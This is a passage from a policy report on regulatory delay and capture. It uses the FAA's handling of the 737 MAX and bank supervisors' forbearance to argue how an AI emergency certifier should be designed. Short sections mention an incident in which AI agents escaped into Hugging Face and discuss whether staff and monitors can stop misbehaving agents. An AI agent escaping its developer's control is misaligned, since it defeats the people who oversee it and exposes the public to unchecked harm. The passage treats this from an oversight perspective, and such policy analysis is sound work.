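| 1 in 10 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 75% |

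The FAA already had some evidence against the first row. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had landed safely. Crews had met the fault at least twice, and one had crashed. The chance of at least one crash in two encounters is about 2% if one crew in 100 fails, and 75% if half of them fail.

Two flights are very little evidence. Investigators looked closely at them because one had crashed, and other crews may have dealt with the fault unnoticed. By December, pilots also had the November directive to help them. Even so, the two flights should have made FAA staff much less confident in a figure of one in 100. Boeing's simulator test would have done the same if the company had shared it.

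An FAA engineer drafted a new risk estimate on 12 March, two days after the second crash. According to Shepardson's Reuters article on the inspector general's 2023 report, the draft put the risk at over 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official noted that this implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. For the 387 aircraft then in service, the December figures would have implied a chance of less than 1% over the same period.

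### Was the FAA right to wait for data?

The FAA defended itself by saying that it makes decisions using data and did not have enough. At a hearing in December 2019, its new head, Stephen Dickson, told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that after the Lion Air crash the agency had not really known the root cause.

Dickson later contradicted this in written answers, saying the FAA had known after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. By the time of its November directive, the agency had also decided that the permanent solution was to redesign the software. It did not yet have a full accident report, but it knew enough about the cause to order a repair.

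Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, gave a franker explanation in an interview with the committee's staff. He said the FAA had decided the changes could wait because pilots are part of the system and it relies on them to do certain things. That argument depends on how well pilots would cope, which more data about the cause of the Lion Air crash would not have settled.

The defence is stronger for the three days after the Ethiopian crash. AVweb quotes the inspector general's finding that emails from those days support the officials' account. The FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but it was hard to interpret and some of it suggested that MCAS was not the cause. If the second crash had been unrelated to the first, caused by a bomb for example, grounding the MAX because of it would have been a false alarm.

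But the officials also knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within minutes of take-off, and that Boeing had not yet fixed a known defect in the type. The Independent reports that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft while investigators worked. The 12 March estimate might have persuaded their superiors, but according to KTVZ, the engineer never completed it and managers never reviewed it, because the FAA lacked detailed flight data. The lack of data therefore also held up the analysis that could have shown whether it was safe to wait for more data.

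Boeing provided some of the last evidence. On the morning of 13 March, its officials showed Bahrami the overlaid paths of the two flights. They also described a part from the wreckage which showed that the wing flaps had been up, and MCAS operates only when the flaps are up. Bahrami walked to the office of the FAA's acting head and said they had to ground the fleet. The FAA announced the order that afternoon, also citing new satellite data.

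Those three days mattered much less than the months before, although they have drawn heavy criticism. A 25% chance of an accident in 60 days is about 0.5% a day for the whole fleet. American airlines had 74 of the 387 aircraft, so three more days of flying in the United States carried a roughly 0.3% risk of an accident. The decision to keep the MAX flying after December exposed passengers everywhere to a danger the FAA had already identified, and 157 people died.

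### Capture or poor analysis?

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's staff called the FAA's weak oversight the "pernicious result of regulatory capture". That seems largely right for the certification of the MAX. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive pilot training, and it kept information about MCAS from the officials who set the training requirements. In January 2021 it admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. The company acted deliberately and changed the officials' decision, which is unusually good evidence of capture by the test that Carpenter and Moss proposed.

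The delay after Lion Air is harder to classify. FAA staff made the one-in-100 assumption themselves, and regulators had long relied on pilots to handle certain faults. According to HSToday, the inspector general concluded that the FAA followed its usual process for assessing risk after the accidents. But that process was poor. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reports that the FAA had not updated the guidance for more than a decade and lacked good figures for how pilots react in unusual situations.

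Boeing still contributed to the delay. Its simulator test might have led FAA staff to choose a worse failure rate, and as late as 30 January 2019 the company told the agency that MCAS did not affect flight safety. But we can't know whether the test would have changed the decision. When the committee's staff listed what the FAA had learned about MCAS after Lion Air, including its reliance on a single sensor, Bahrami said none of it had raised serious red flags.

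Bahrami's career has attracted suspicion. Bahrami worked at McDonnell Douglas for ten years, joined the FAA in 1989, left in 2013 for a trade association that represents Boeing, and returned in 2017 to run aviation safety. This is a clear example of the revolving door between regulator and industry, but Bahrami had no part in certifying the MAX. Emails show that a Boeing vice-president arranged a call with Bahrami about Lion Air for 25 January 2019. Bahrami did not recall any such conversation, and the committee could not establish whether it took place. There is not enough evidence here to show that Boeing influenced the decision.

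Press reports at the time said that Muilenburg also tried to bypass the FAA by calling President Trump on 12 March to tell him the MAX was safe. The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day, so the call can have delayed the order by a day at most.

The most likely explanation is that Boeing captured part of the certification and the FAA then made a bad estimate from the figures Boeing had left it. An honest official working from those figures could have kept the MAX flying. The FAA also had a habit of trusting Boeing, even though in 1996 Congress had removed the agency's duty to promote aviation.

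Boeing continued to influence the FAA after the MAX was grounded. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that during tests to return the plane to service, the company inappropriately influenced an FAA simulator study of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA's 2018 estimate had rested on a related assumption, that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. The FAA told DeFazio and Larsen, two senior members of the House committee, that it had taken no action against individuals at Boeing over the plan to play down MCAS.

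### One day for the door plug

The FAA acted much faster in 2024. On 5 January a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Although nobody had died, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

The earlier crashes had surely made officials more cautious, but this was also an easier decision by the earlier formula. The evidence was strong, since a missing panel is much harder to dispute than a flight trace and nobody could blame the pilots. A false alarm would have done little harm, because the order covered only aircraft with that type of panel and airlines could return each one to service after an inspection.

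The Windsor accident had most of these features too. A door had visibly come off, the crew had done nothing wrong, and an order could have covered one part of one type of aircraft. Instead of issuing one, the FAA's head made a private agreement with the manufacturer. Strong evidence and a narrow remedy make a fast order easier but don't guarantee it.

In 2024 the FAA also stopped Boeing from increasing production of the MAX. A production limit costs a company less than a grounding, and it lets the regulator keep pressure on the company after the aircraft return to service.

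### The 2020 law, and Boeing's return to certifying

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to make it safer. According to airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*, the act required changes at the FAA and more staff for the division that oversees Boeing. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and bans managers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA.

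Later audits suggest that the reforms have been slow to work. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) found that Boeing's delegation programme still did not make its staff independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations and said it would carry them out by 2025. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) judged those processes ineffective.

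An April 2026 audit examined the FAA's response to two bird strikes in 2023, after which a safety device in the MAX's engines let smoke into the aircraft. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that an FAA review board did not fully resolve several concerns that accident investigators had raised. In 2018, a board of the same kind had considered the estimate of 15 crashes. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the FAA had again followed its own policy, and the inspector general again thought it should look more closely.

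Boeing has regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for its own jets, which the FAA took away for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA said Boeing could certify all of these aircraft from the following week, because the two sets of inspectors had been reaching similar findings (Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

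The trial of alternating weeks was sensible, but Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own, so they had every reason to be careful. In the Gujarat experiment, engineers repeated auditors' readings without warning. Now that the trial is over, the FAA could repeat Boeing's inspections on a random sample of aircraft in the same way.

These certificates are also narrower in scope than the design approval the FAA got wrong in 2017. They confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS was part of that design, so an inspector could have checked every MAX perfectly without finding the flaw.

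### What carries over to AI

The FAA could make its estimate because hundreds of almost identical aircraft were flying, with recorders on board and known failure rates for their parts. A certifier of AI emergencies will have no comparable fleet, because developers replace their models every few months and the same model may behave differently in another company's software. Nobody could estimate how many escapes to expect over a model's lifetime with nearly as much confidence.

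The MAX case suggests that better statistics would help a certifier less than one might expect, because the FAA already had an estimate and it depended on a guess about how people would act. For AI, the corresponding guess is that a company's staff and monitors will stop a misbehaving agent in time. A developer who relies on this should have to show how often its staff and monitors have done so in realistic tests, and a certifier should calculate what happens if the true rate is ten times worse.

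The aviation regulator also had a warning before each disaster, and a prompt order might have prevented the deaths that followed. Like the Windsor accident, the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed a dangerous failure without killing anyone. After a near miss like that, a company can plausibly say that a voluntary repair is enough, and an official will be tempted to agree. If the certifier accepts a voluntary repair, it could at least set a written deadline and check the work itself.

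The order in which countries grounded the MAX shows the value of having several regulators. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes that the FAA followed China, the European Union and Canada. On 12 March the FAA complained that no other authority had given it data to justify a grounding. The others had apparently acted on the similarity between the crashes, which anyone could see. They may have been more cautious, but they also had less to lose by grounding an American aircraft. A foreign regulator can be free of one company's influence and still have interests of its own. China was in a trade dispute with the United States, and Europe is the home of Airbus, Boeing's main competitor.

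Foreign governments would find it much harder to act alone against an AI model than against an aircraft. China could keep the MAX out of its airspace without asking the FAA, and this immediately made Chinese passengers safer. If Canada blocked a dangerous American model, the developer could keep running it on servers in Texas, where it might still help somebody attack a Canadian power grid. The block would have no effect on a model that the developer used only internally.

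Foreign officials might not know there was a problem. The world learns of an airliner crash within hours, but an AI agent's escape may be visible only in its developer's logs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to share safety information with other countries as fully as possible after an accident. An AI certifier would have to share its warnings earlier, while they were still confidential, for foreign governments to be able to challenge a decision to wait.

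## Finance: supervisors who saw trouble and held back

In March 2019 FAA officials could say that they did not yet know why two aircraft had crashed. Bank supervisors have usually had less excuse for waiting, because in most of the failures below, examiners had written down what was wrong months or years before their agency took strong action. Economists call it forbearance when a supervisor has grounds to use a power and chooses not to.

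Forbearance is sometimes sensible, because a bank that has lost money in a brief panic may recover if the supervisor leaves it open. But owners with nothing left to lose have a reason to gamble. Suppose a bank owes $100 million more than it owns. Closing it today costs the deposit insurer $100 million. If the supervisor waits, the owners can make a bet with a 40% chance of gaining $200 million and a 60% chance of losing $200 million. A win leaves them $100 million ahead, and a loss leaves them no worse off. The insurer pays nothing if they win and $300 million if they lose, which averages $180 million. The bet may tempt the supervisor too, since a win would mean that nobody had to announce a failure.

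### Why acting against a bank resembles a declaration

Bank supervisors work under many of the conditions an AI certifier would face. Most of their evidence comes from the bank's own files, and they keep their ratings confidential, so outsiders rarely know about a warning. The bank's managers ask for more time and often believe they can fix the problem.

Supervisors also fear starting a panic. John Reich ran the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw American savings banks until Congress abolished it after the 2008 crisis. In *Statement of John M. Reich regarding Washington Mutual Bank*, Reich (2010) told the Senate that the mere presence of the deposit insurer's staff could alarm a community if people heard about it.

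The fear of making doubts public is better founded in banking than it would be in AI. If depositors learn that a supervisor doubts their bank, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail when it would otherwise have survived. Publishing a certifier's doubts about a model doesn't make the model more dangerous, unless it shows attackers what to look for.

### Lincoln Savings

Lincoln Savings and Loan was a thrift (a bank that takes savings and traditionally makes home loans) in Irvine, California. After Charles Keating's company, American Continental, bought it in 1984, Lincoln put much of its depositors' money into raw land, company shares and junk bonds.

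In March 1986, federal and state examiners reported that Lincoln Savings and Loan had exceeded a limit on direct investments by $600 million and that some of its records were inadequate or did not exist. Seidman, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, later asked the FDIC's own examiners how they would have reacted to that report. In *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California*, Seidman (1989) told Congress that they said they would have sought an immediate order to stop the hazardous operations.

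Keating had made large political contributions to five senators. On 2 April 1987 four of them met Edwin Gray, who chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the national thrift regulator. Gray later testified that they offered a deal in which Lincoln would make more home loans if regulators stopped pressing it to give up riskier investments. The senators denied this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Five Senators Face Ethics Inquiry Over Lincoln S&L*. A week after the Gray meeting, all five met the San Francisco officials who were examining Lincoln.

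The meetings did not change the examiners' minds. By 1 May they had decided that the government needed to seize Lincoln or otherwise take control of its activities. In July Danny Wall replaced Gray. Wall rejected the recommendation and, after complaints and lobbying by Lincoln's managers, took Lincoln away from the San Francisco office (Los Angeles Times' *Gonzalez Rips Regulators Over Lincoln S&L*). Seidman warned Wall that this set a very bad precedent.

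The government seized Lincoln on 14 April 1989, almost two years after the San Francisco officials had wanted to act. Examiners had classed $47 million of its assets as problems in 1986 and $801 million in July 1988. The failure cost taxpayers $2.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Nobody can say how much an earlier seizure would have saved, because Lincoln had already made many of its worst investments by 1987.

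Wall argued in his defence that the regulators "did not have a solid case" in the autumn of 1987, when Lincoln appeared solvent and well capitalised. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Trust Keating’ Policy Assailed by House Panel* (1989) reports that Wall denied any political influence and said that a 1988 agreement with Lincoln had given examiners the access to its books that later led to the seizure. His defence has some merit, since even the critical examination of July 1988 found that Lincoln met its capital requirement.

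Other evidence from the same hearing counts against Wall, who had met Keating three times during the investigation. Darrel Dochow, whom Wall put in charge of the case, testified that he had a feeling the board's members wanted it "resolved on a friendly basis".

This is strong evidence of capture, because examiners had set out the danger, Lincoln's managers lobbied against them, and Washington then removed them. The senators' role is less certain. The Senate Ethics Committee found that one of them, Alan Cranston, had improperly linked fund-raising with official acts for Lincoln (Los Angeles Times (1991)), but that finding doesn't explain why Wall refused to act. A Secretary of Commerce could delay an AI declaration in the same way, by giving the case to a new team after the first one had raised the alarm.

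### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, was the largest institution supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's fee income between 2003 and 2008. That share of the fees the OTS collected in 2008 would be $32 million to $40 million.

The OTS did not neglect the bank. The figures below come from *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. The overall rating runs from 1 (sound) to 5 (extremely unsafe).

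| Start of examination | Examiners' hours | Findings | Overall rating | Enforcement over lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 2 | None |
| March 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 2 | None |
| March 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 2 | None |
| March 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 2 | None |
| January 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 2 | None |
| September 2007 | 31,273 | 104 | 3, then 4 | Two informal agreements |

Many of the 545 findings were minor, but examiners called 67 of them criticisms, the most serious kind, and some came up year after year. The examiners complained about implausible incomes on loan applications and poor control of outside brokers. By 2007 the bank had 14 staff overseeing more than 34,000 brokers. The OTS relied largely on Washington Mutual's own computer system to track whether the bank had fixed the problems. When examiners found something serious, the bank often replaced the manager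 responsible and then asked for time for the new one to settle in.

Examiners told the inspectors general that it would have been hard to lower the rating while the bank was making money and borrowers were repaying. Under the agency's own guidance, profitable loans were not enough to show that a risky lender was sound.

In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) asked Washington Mutual for two informal agreements. A bank employee drafted the first, and the OTS's regional director accepted it although two colleagues objected that it required no specific corrections. The OTS announced the second in June. The bank's chief executive pressed for delay, and the OTSagreed to drop an outside review of the bank's board. The OTS signed it on 7 September and closed the bank 18 days later, after depositors had withdrawn $16.4 billion in ten days.

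JPMorgan Chase bought Washington Mutual for $1.9 billion, so the insurance fund lost nothing. The FDIC had estimated that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion, nearly the whole fund. Shareholders still lost heavily, and investors held many bad mortgages that the bank had sold.

Reich blamed the bank's failure on the run by depositors, and argued that the bank would have survived if Congress had raised the deposit insurance limit two weeks sooner. The inspectors general replied that loan losses would eventually have used up its capital. They also accepted that earlier enforcement might not have saved the bank.

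### Did the fees matter?

Reich told the Senate that concern for revenue had never influenced OTS decisions, and called the suggestion an insult to examiners. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* cites an email that calls the bank the "largest constituent", but concludes only that conflicts of interest may have made the OTS less willing to be tough.

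The FDIC did not depend on Washington Mutual's money, because until 2007 the law barred it from charging premiums to the safest class of banks, which included Washington Mutual. Yet its examiners were slow too. On the FDIC's private scale from A (low concern) to E (serious concern), they rated the bank between B and C from 2004 until the middle of 2007, partly because its loans were performing well. Two agencies with different incentives made much the same mistake, which suggests that a shared belief about mortgages explains more of their slowness in those years than fees do.

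In early 2008 the FDIC lowered its own rating of the bank to D and wanted a worse official rating, but the OTS did not agree until a week before the closure. The OTS had also restricted the FDIC's access to the bank's files for years. Under an agreement between the two agencies, the FDIC could inspect files on site only after showing that a bank was risky, but it needed the files to show this. Fees could explain the OTS's resistance, but so could an agency's ordinary dislike of interference. An FDIC official told Senate staff that enforcing the rules independently would have looked like an "act of war".

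The best evidence of capture is the OTS's handling of federal guidance on risky mortgages. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the OTS opposed tighter guidance in 2006, using Washington Mutual's figures on the business the bank would lose. Once the guidance came out, the OTS gave thrifts more than a year to comply. Washington Mutual calculated that the new standards would cut its lending by a third and decided not to apply them until it had to.

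The regulator used an argument the bank had supplied, and the bank got its delay. But Reich may have agreed with the bank anyway. Reich's "greatest regret" was not eliminating loans made without proof of income, which Reich said were allowed because West Coast lenders had made them for more than 20 years with few losses.

### IndyMac's $18 million

The OTS gave more direct help to IndyMac, another big mortgage lender it supervised. In May 2008 IndyMac's auditors proposed corrections that would have pushed its capital ratio for 31 March below 10%, the minimum for a "well-capitalised" bank. IndyMac would then have needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, the large sums that brokers place with banks on behalf of savers.

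On 9 May IndyMac's parent company paid $50 million into the bank. In a phone call that day, the chief executive asked the OTS's western regional director whether the bank could count some of the money as though it had arrived by 31 March. The director agreed without asking for documents, and IndyMac backdated $18 million, just enough to keep its status (Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009)). The Los Angeles Times' *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac* identifies the director as Darrel Dochow, who had handled Lincoln for Wall.

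The OTS closed IndyMac 63 days after the call, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion. IndyMac's parent had $18.3 million in cash on 31 March, but its board had intended the money for the next quarter, and the bank had no claim to it without a signed promise to pay. International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating* quotes a defence of the backdating that treats the dispute as one about a missing piece of paper, because the accounts would have been acceptable if the parent had signed that promise before the quarter ended.

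The company asked for a false date and an official approved it, which is unusually clear evidence that the industry acted and that its action affected a decision. We don't know whether honest accounts would have led to an earlier closure. The FDIC would then have had to decide on the brokered deposits, and as an outside agency it might have been less patient. ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* reports that the inspector general thought the OTS should have labelled IndyMac a troubled institution as early as May.

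Five other thrifts backdated capital, and the OTS made only one of them reverse the entry. In one case a senior OTS official told the thrift to backdate. That looks like forbearance without capture, unless the thrift had first asked to do so.

Dochow told the Senate in 2010 that a simple request from a supervisor had often been enough to get a problem fixed (Dochow (2010), in *Oral Statement of Darrel Dochow*). That may be true of most banks, and it makes it easy for supervisors to keep making requests to a bank that ignores them.

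### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the biggest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. Beim found that many staff thought supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Managers sought consensus and passed findings through so many layers of review that little was left of them, and examiners were afraid to speak up in case they were wrong (Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014)).

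One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to take the remark out, and he refused. The officers gave no argument and seemed embarrassed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

Despite that quotation, Beim's findings are better evidence of excessive caution than of capture. They describe habits inside the New York Fed, and the published extracts identify no action by a bank that caused them. Banks may well have encouraged those habits in the ways Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts. But Dudley commissioned the study and let Beim investigate freely, which a thoroughly captured institution would be unlikely to do.

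Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one, a senior supervisor described a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady", and the deal went ahead. Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and said that managers pressed her to soften that finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after about seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling that dispute.

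The recordings are rare direct evidence of how supervisors talk when they don't expect the public to hear. But journalists broadcast only a small part of them, and no disaster followed from the Goldman decisions, so we can't say the Fed acted late. If the Santander deal was legal, the Fed's supervisors may also have lacked the power to stop it.

In 2009 a team of Federal Reserve experts recommended a full examination of JPMorgan's chief investment office. The New York Fed never carried it out, the Fed's inspector general found in a report described by National Review. In 2012 the office lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. An examination might have missed the problem, and a shortage of examiners could explain the omission just as well as deference to the bank.

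Dudley told senators in November 2014 that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat, and that the job was to make sure a bank was run well enough not to catch fire. But a supervisor also has to act when prevention fails, and one who has spent years helping managers improve may be slow to decide that improvement has failed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its fund at $20 billion.

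Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. The Fed blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew or done enough to get known problems fixed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and were still working on it seven months later.

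Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, though no written policy required this. In terms of the earlier formula, they had come to believe that their superiors wanted a higher threshold.

The review also blamed weaker rules. Congress relaxed requirements for all but the largest banks in 2018, and the Fed relaxed them further in 2019. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's concession that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

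This evidence fits weak law and a slow process better than capture of the supervisors. The bank did lobby for the weaker law. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged the Senate in 2015 to raise the size at which banks became subject to strict rules. Becker also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. That looks bad, but directors there have no role in supervision, and the review produced no evidence that his seat led to any leniency.

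The review deserves some scepticism because Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led it. KQED notes that in the July before the failure, Barr had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes. Barr therefore had an interest in blaming the failure on Quarles's policies rather than on his own eight months in charge.

### Rating agencies and late downgrades

Credit rating agencies are private certifiers. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. American regulators used these grades to decide what banks and other investors could safely hold.

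Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all rated the energy company Enron investment grade until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy. Its shares had already lost about 95% of their value that year, so ordinary investors had seen the trouble before the agencies formally recognised it.

The rating agencies said, correctly, that Enron had lied to them. They also knew that a downgrade would let lenders demand billions of dollars early, which might destroy the company. On 8 November Robert Rubin, a former Treasury Secretary then working for Citigroup, one of Enron's lenders, asked a Treasury official about calling the agencies to suggest an alternative to an immediate downgrade, and the official advised against it. A rival, Dynegy, was then planning to buy Enron, and the agencies downgraded Enron's debt to junk when that deal collapsed. Enron's fraud and the agencies' fear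 of causing its failure explain the delay fairly well, and there is little sign that the fees Enron paid them caused it.

The evidence about mortgage securities is more damaging. Subprime borrowers, who had poor credit, were defaulting in large numbers in 2006, and New Century, one of the biggest subprime lenders, went bankrupt in April 2007. Moody's waited until 10 July to downgrade 399 subprime securities at once. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report.

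A shared belief is again part of the explanation, because the rating agencies' models, like the banks' own, underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But in 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states, without admitting that it had broken the law. It acknowledged that it had decided when to update a rating model partly based on the effect on its business with issuers, and that in 2007 it kept confirming good ratings while expecting to downgrade similar securities.

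Issuers could take their business to a more generous agency, and S&P changed its behaviour to keep them. This meets the test for capture, except that the agencies are private. Kempf's study of Moody's looked at analysts who hoped for jobs at banks, but here the pressure came through the firm's income, so even analysts who didn't want to leave would have felt it. An IVO that a developer chose and paid could face the same pressure over when to adopt a harder test.

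### What bank supervisors have and an AI certifier would lack

American banks report their condition every quarter in a standard format, and the law sorts them into five classes by capital. IndyMac's managers and a friendly official moved the bank from one class to another, but auditors' papers later showed what they had done and the dollar amount involved. The official measure can also miss the danger. Washington Mutual counted as well capitalised until the day it closed, so it never triggered the law that forces supervisors to act when capital runs low. AI developers have no common reporting format. If two companies each told a certifier that their models were "under control", the certifier would have no agreed figure for comparing them.

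Bank supervisors can also compare a loan with millions of earlier ones, but in 2006 that record misled them because it came mostly from years of rising house prices. The Senate subcommittee found that Washington Mutual had no realistic data on losses in a flat or falling market. A certifier should be wary if an AI developer points to a year without a serious incident, as examiners pointed to borrowers who were still repaying, because that record would come from weaker models doing easier work.

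The biggest practical difference is that regulators know how to close a bank. They shut 25 in the United States in 2008 and 140 in 2009. The FDIC takes control, keeps services running, works out the losses and looks for the cheapest way to sell or wind up the business. Washington Mutual's branches opened under JPMorgan the morning after the closure. Because most customers barely notice, a mistaken closure harms the bank's owners far more than the public.

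Even this procedure works less well when a company has warning. The day before the government took over Lincoln, its parent put itself and 11 of Lincoln's subsidiaries into bankruptcy, which cut off a source of cash. The parent also withheld some of the subsidiaries' records, and the government was still fighting for them in court in September. The FRONTIER Act would normally give an AI developer advance notice of an order, and so a similar opportunity to act before the order takes effect.

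No buyer could take over a dangerous AI model and keep it running safely for its customers. A hospital that relied on the model would need a replacement within hours. A certifier could require each large developer to keep an older, better-understood model on standby, and could rehearse the switch with a few customers every year. That would reduce the harm from a false alarm and give the certifier's staff some practice before their first real order.

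## Triggers, deadlines and the burden of proof

Examiners made 545 findings at Washington Mutual, and their agency could still choose to wait. Congress could give an AI certifier less room to wait by requiring it to explain any refusal to certify an emergency, by setting a deadline for its decision, or by having emergency measures start unless it objects. Congress could also take the decision away from the certifier and have a measurement trigger the emergency measures automatically.

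### Reasons, deadlines and defaults

The mildest of these designs makes the certifier answer every referral in writing. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the Secretary of Commerce to give written reasons for a final order and for refusing a developer's request to lift one, but not for setting a warning aside. A useful refusal to act on a warning would state how likely the Secretary thought an emergency was, what an order would have cost, and what evidence would change the decision. Investigators could later compare those figures with the staff's own estimates. A captured Secretary could still refuse, and lawyers might soon reduce the reasons to standard phrases, but there would be a signed and dated record of each refusal.

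A deadline stops the certifier from waiting indefinitely, but it can also lead to a premature refusal. In the earlier example, the odds of an emergency start at 1 to 99 and double every week. A certifier who had to decide after one week would see a 2% chance and rightly refuse, although two and a half weeks later the evidence would justify a declaration. Refusals should therefore expire, as orders do under the bill. If each refusal lapsed after seven days, the Secretary would have to sign a new one every week, and would have to justify ignoring a 14% chance of catastrophe when signing the fourth.

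Agencies also miss deadlines. A court can order an agency to decide, but the lawsuit would probably outlast the emergency.

A default rule deals with this by starting the emergency measures unless an official objects. For instance, a limited freeze could begin 72 hours after a referral from an IVO, unless the Secretary rejected the referral in writing. The developer would gain nothing from a slow Secretary and would need an official to sign a statement that the model could keep running. But the developer would have more reason to pressure the IVO, which it chooses and pays under the July bill. A default rule would work much better if the government assigned the IVOs.

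The default measure should also cost less than a full shutdown. Suppose a freeze halts training and new internal uses but does not affect customers. If it costs a tenth as much as a shutdown and prevents half the harm, the certifier should order it at a fifth of the odds that would justify a shutdown. In the example, the certifier would order the freeze at a probability of 2.2%, which the evidence supports after 1.1 weeks, compared with 3.5 weeks for a shutdown.

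A certifier who gave industry's costs five times their proper weight would order this freeze after 3.5 weeks, when an unbiased certifier would order a shutdown. A first step that costs industry little can therefore make up for a lot of bias. But the step has to suit the danger, because a freeze on training would not stop a model that was already helping customers build a weapon.

### Prompt corrective action

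Congress tried something close to an automatic trigger for banks. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks, which often left the problems unsolved. GAO concluded that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. Its *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) reported that the 1980s crisis had cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion.

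Later in 1991 Congress passed a law that sorts banks into categories by their capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer have to. The law, *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, requires regulators to take prompt corrective action to resolve a bank's problems at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund. Regulators use several capital ratios, and the table gives the best-known one for the first four categories.

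| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to raise capital, normally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
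| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | The regulator must close or take over the bank within 90 days, unless it and the deposit insurer agree that another course is better |

The number of banks in the bottom three categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, though GAO attributed this partly to a strong economy. Then the financial crisis came, and by June 2011 more than 300 banks had failed, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion (GAO, *Bank Regulation*, 2011).

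American Banker's *GAO* reports that the fund's losses were not much smaller at failed banks that had gone through the mandatory steps than at those that hadn't. This comparison is a little unfair to the law because it leaves out banks that raised capital in time and survived. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that banks held more capital after the law passed, without taking more risk to compensate. Some of the law's benefit may therefore have come from banks that never reached a trigger.

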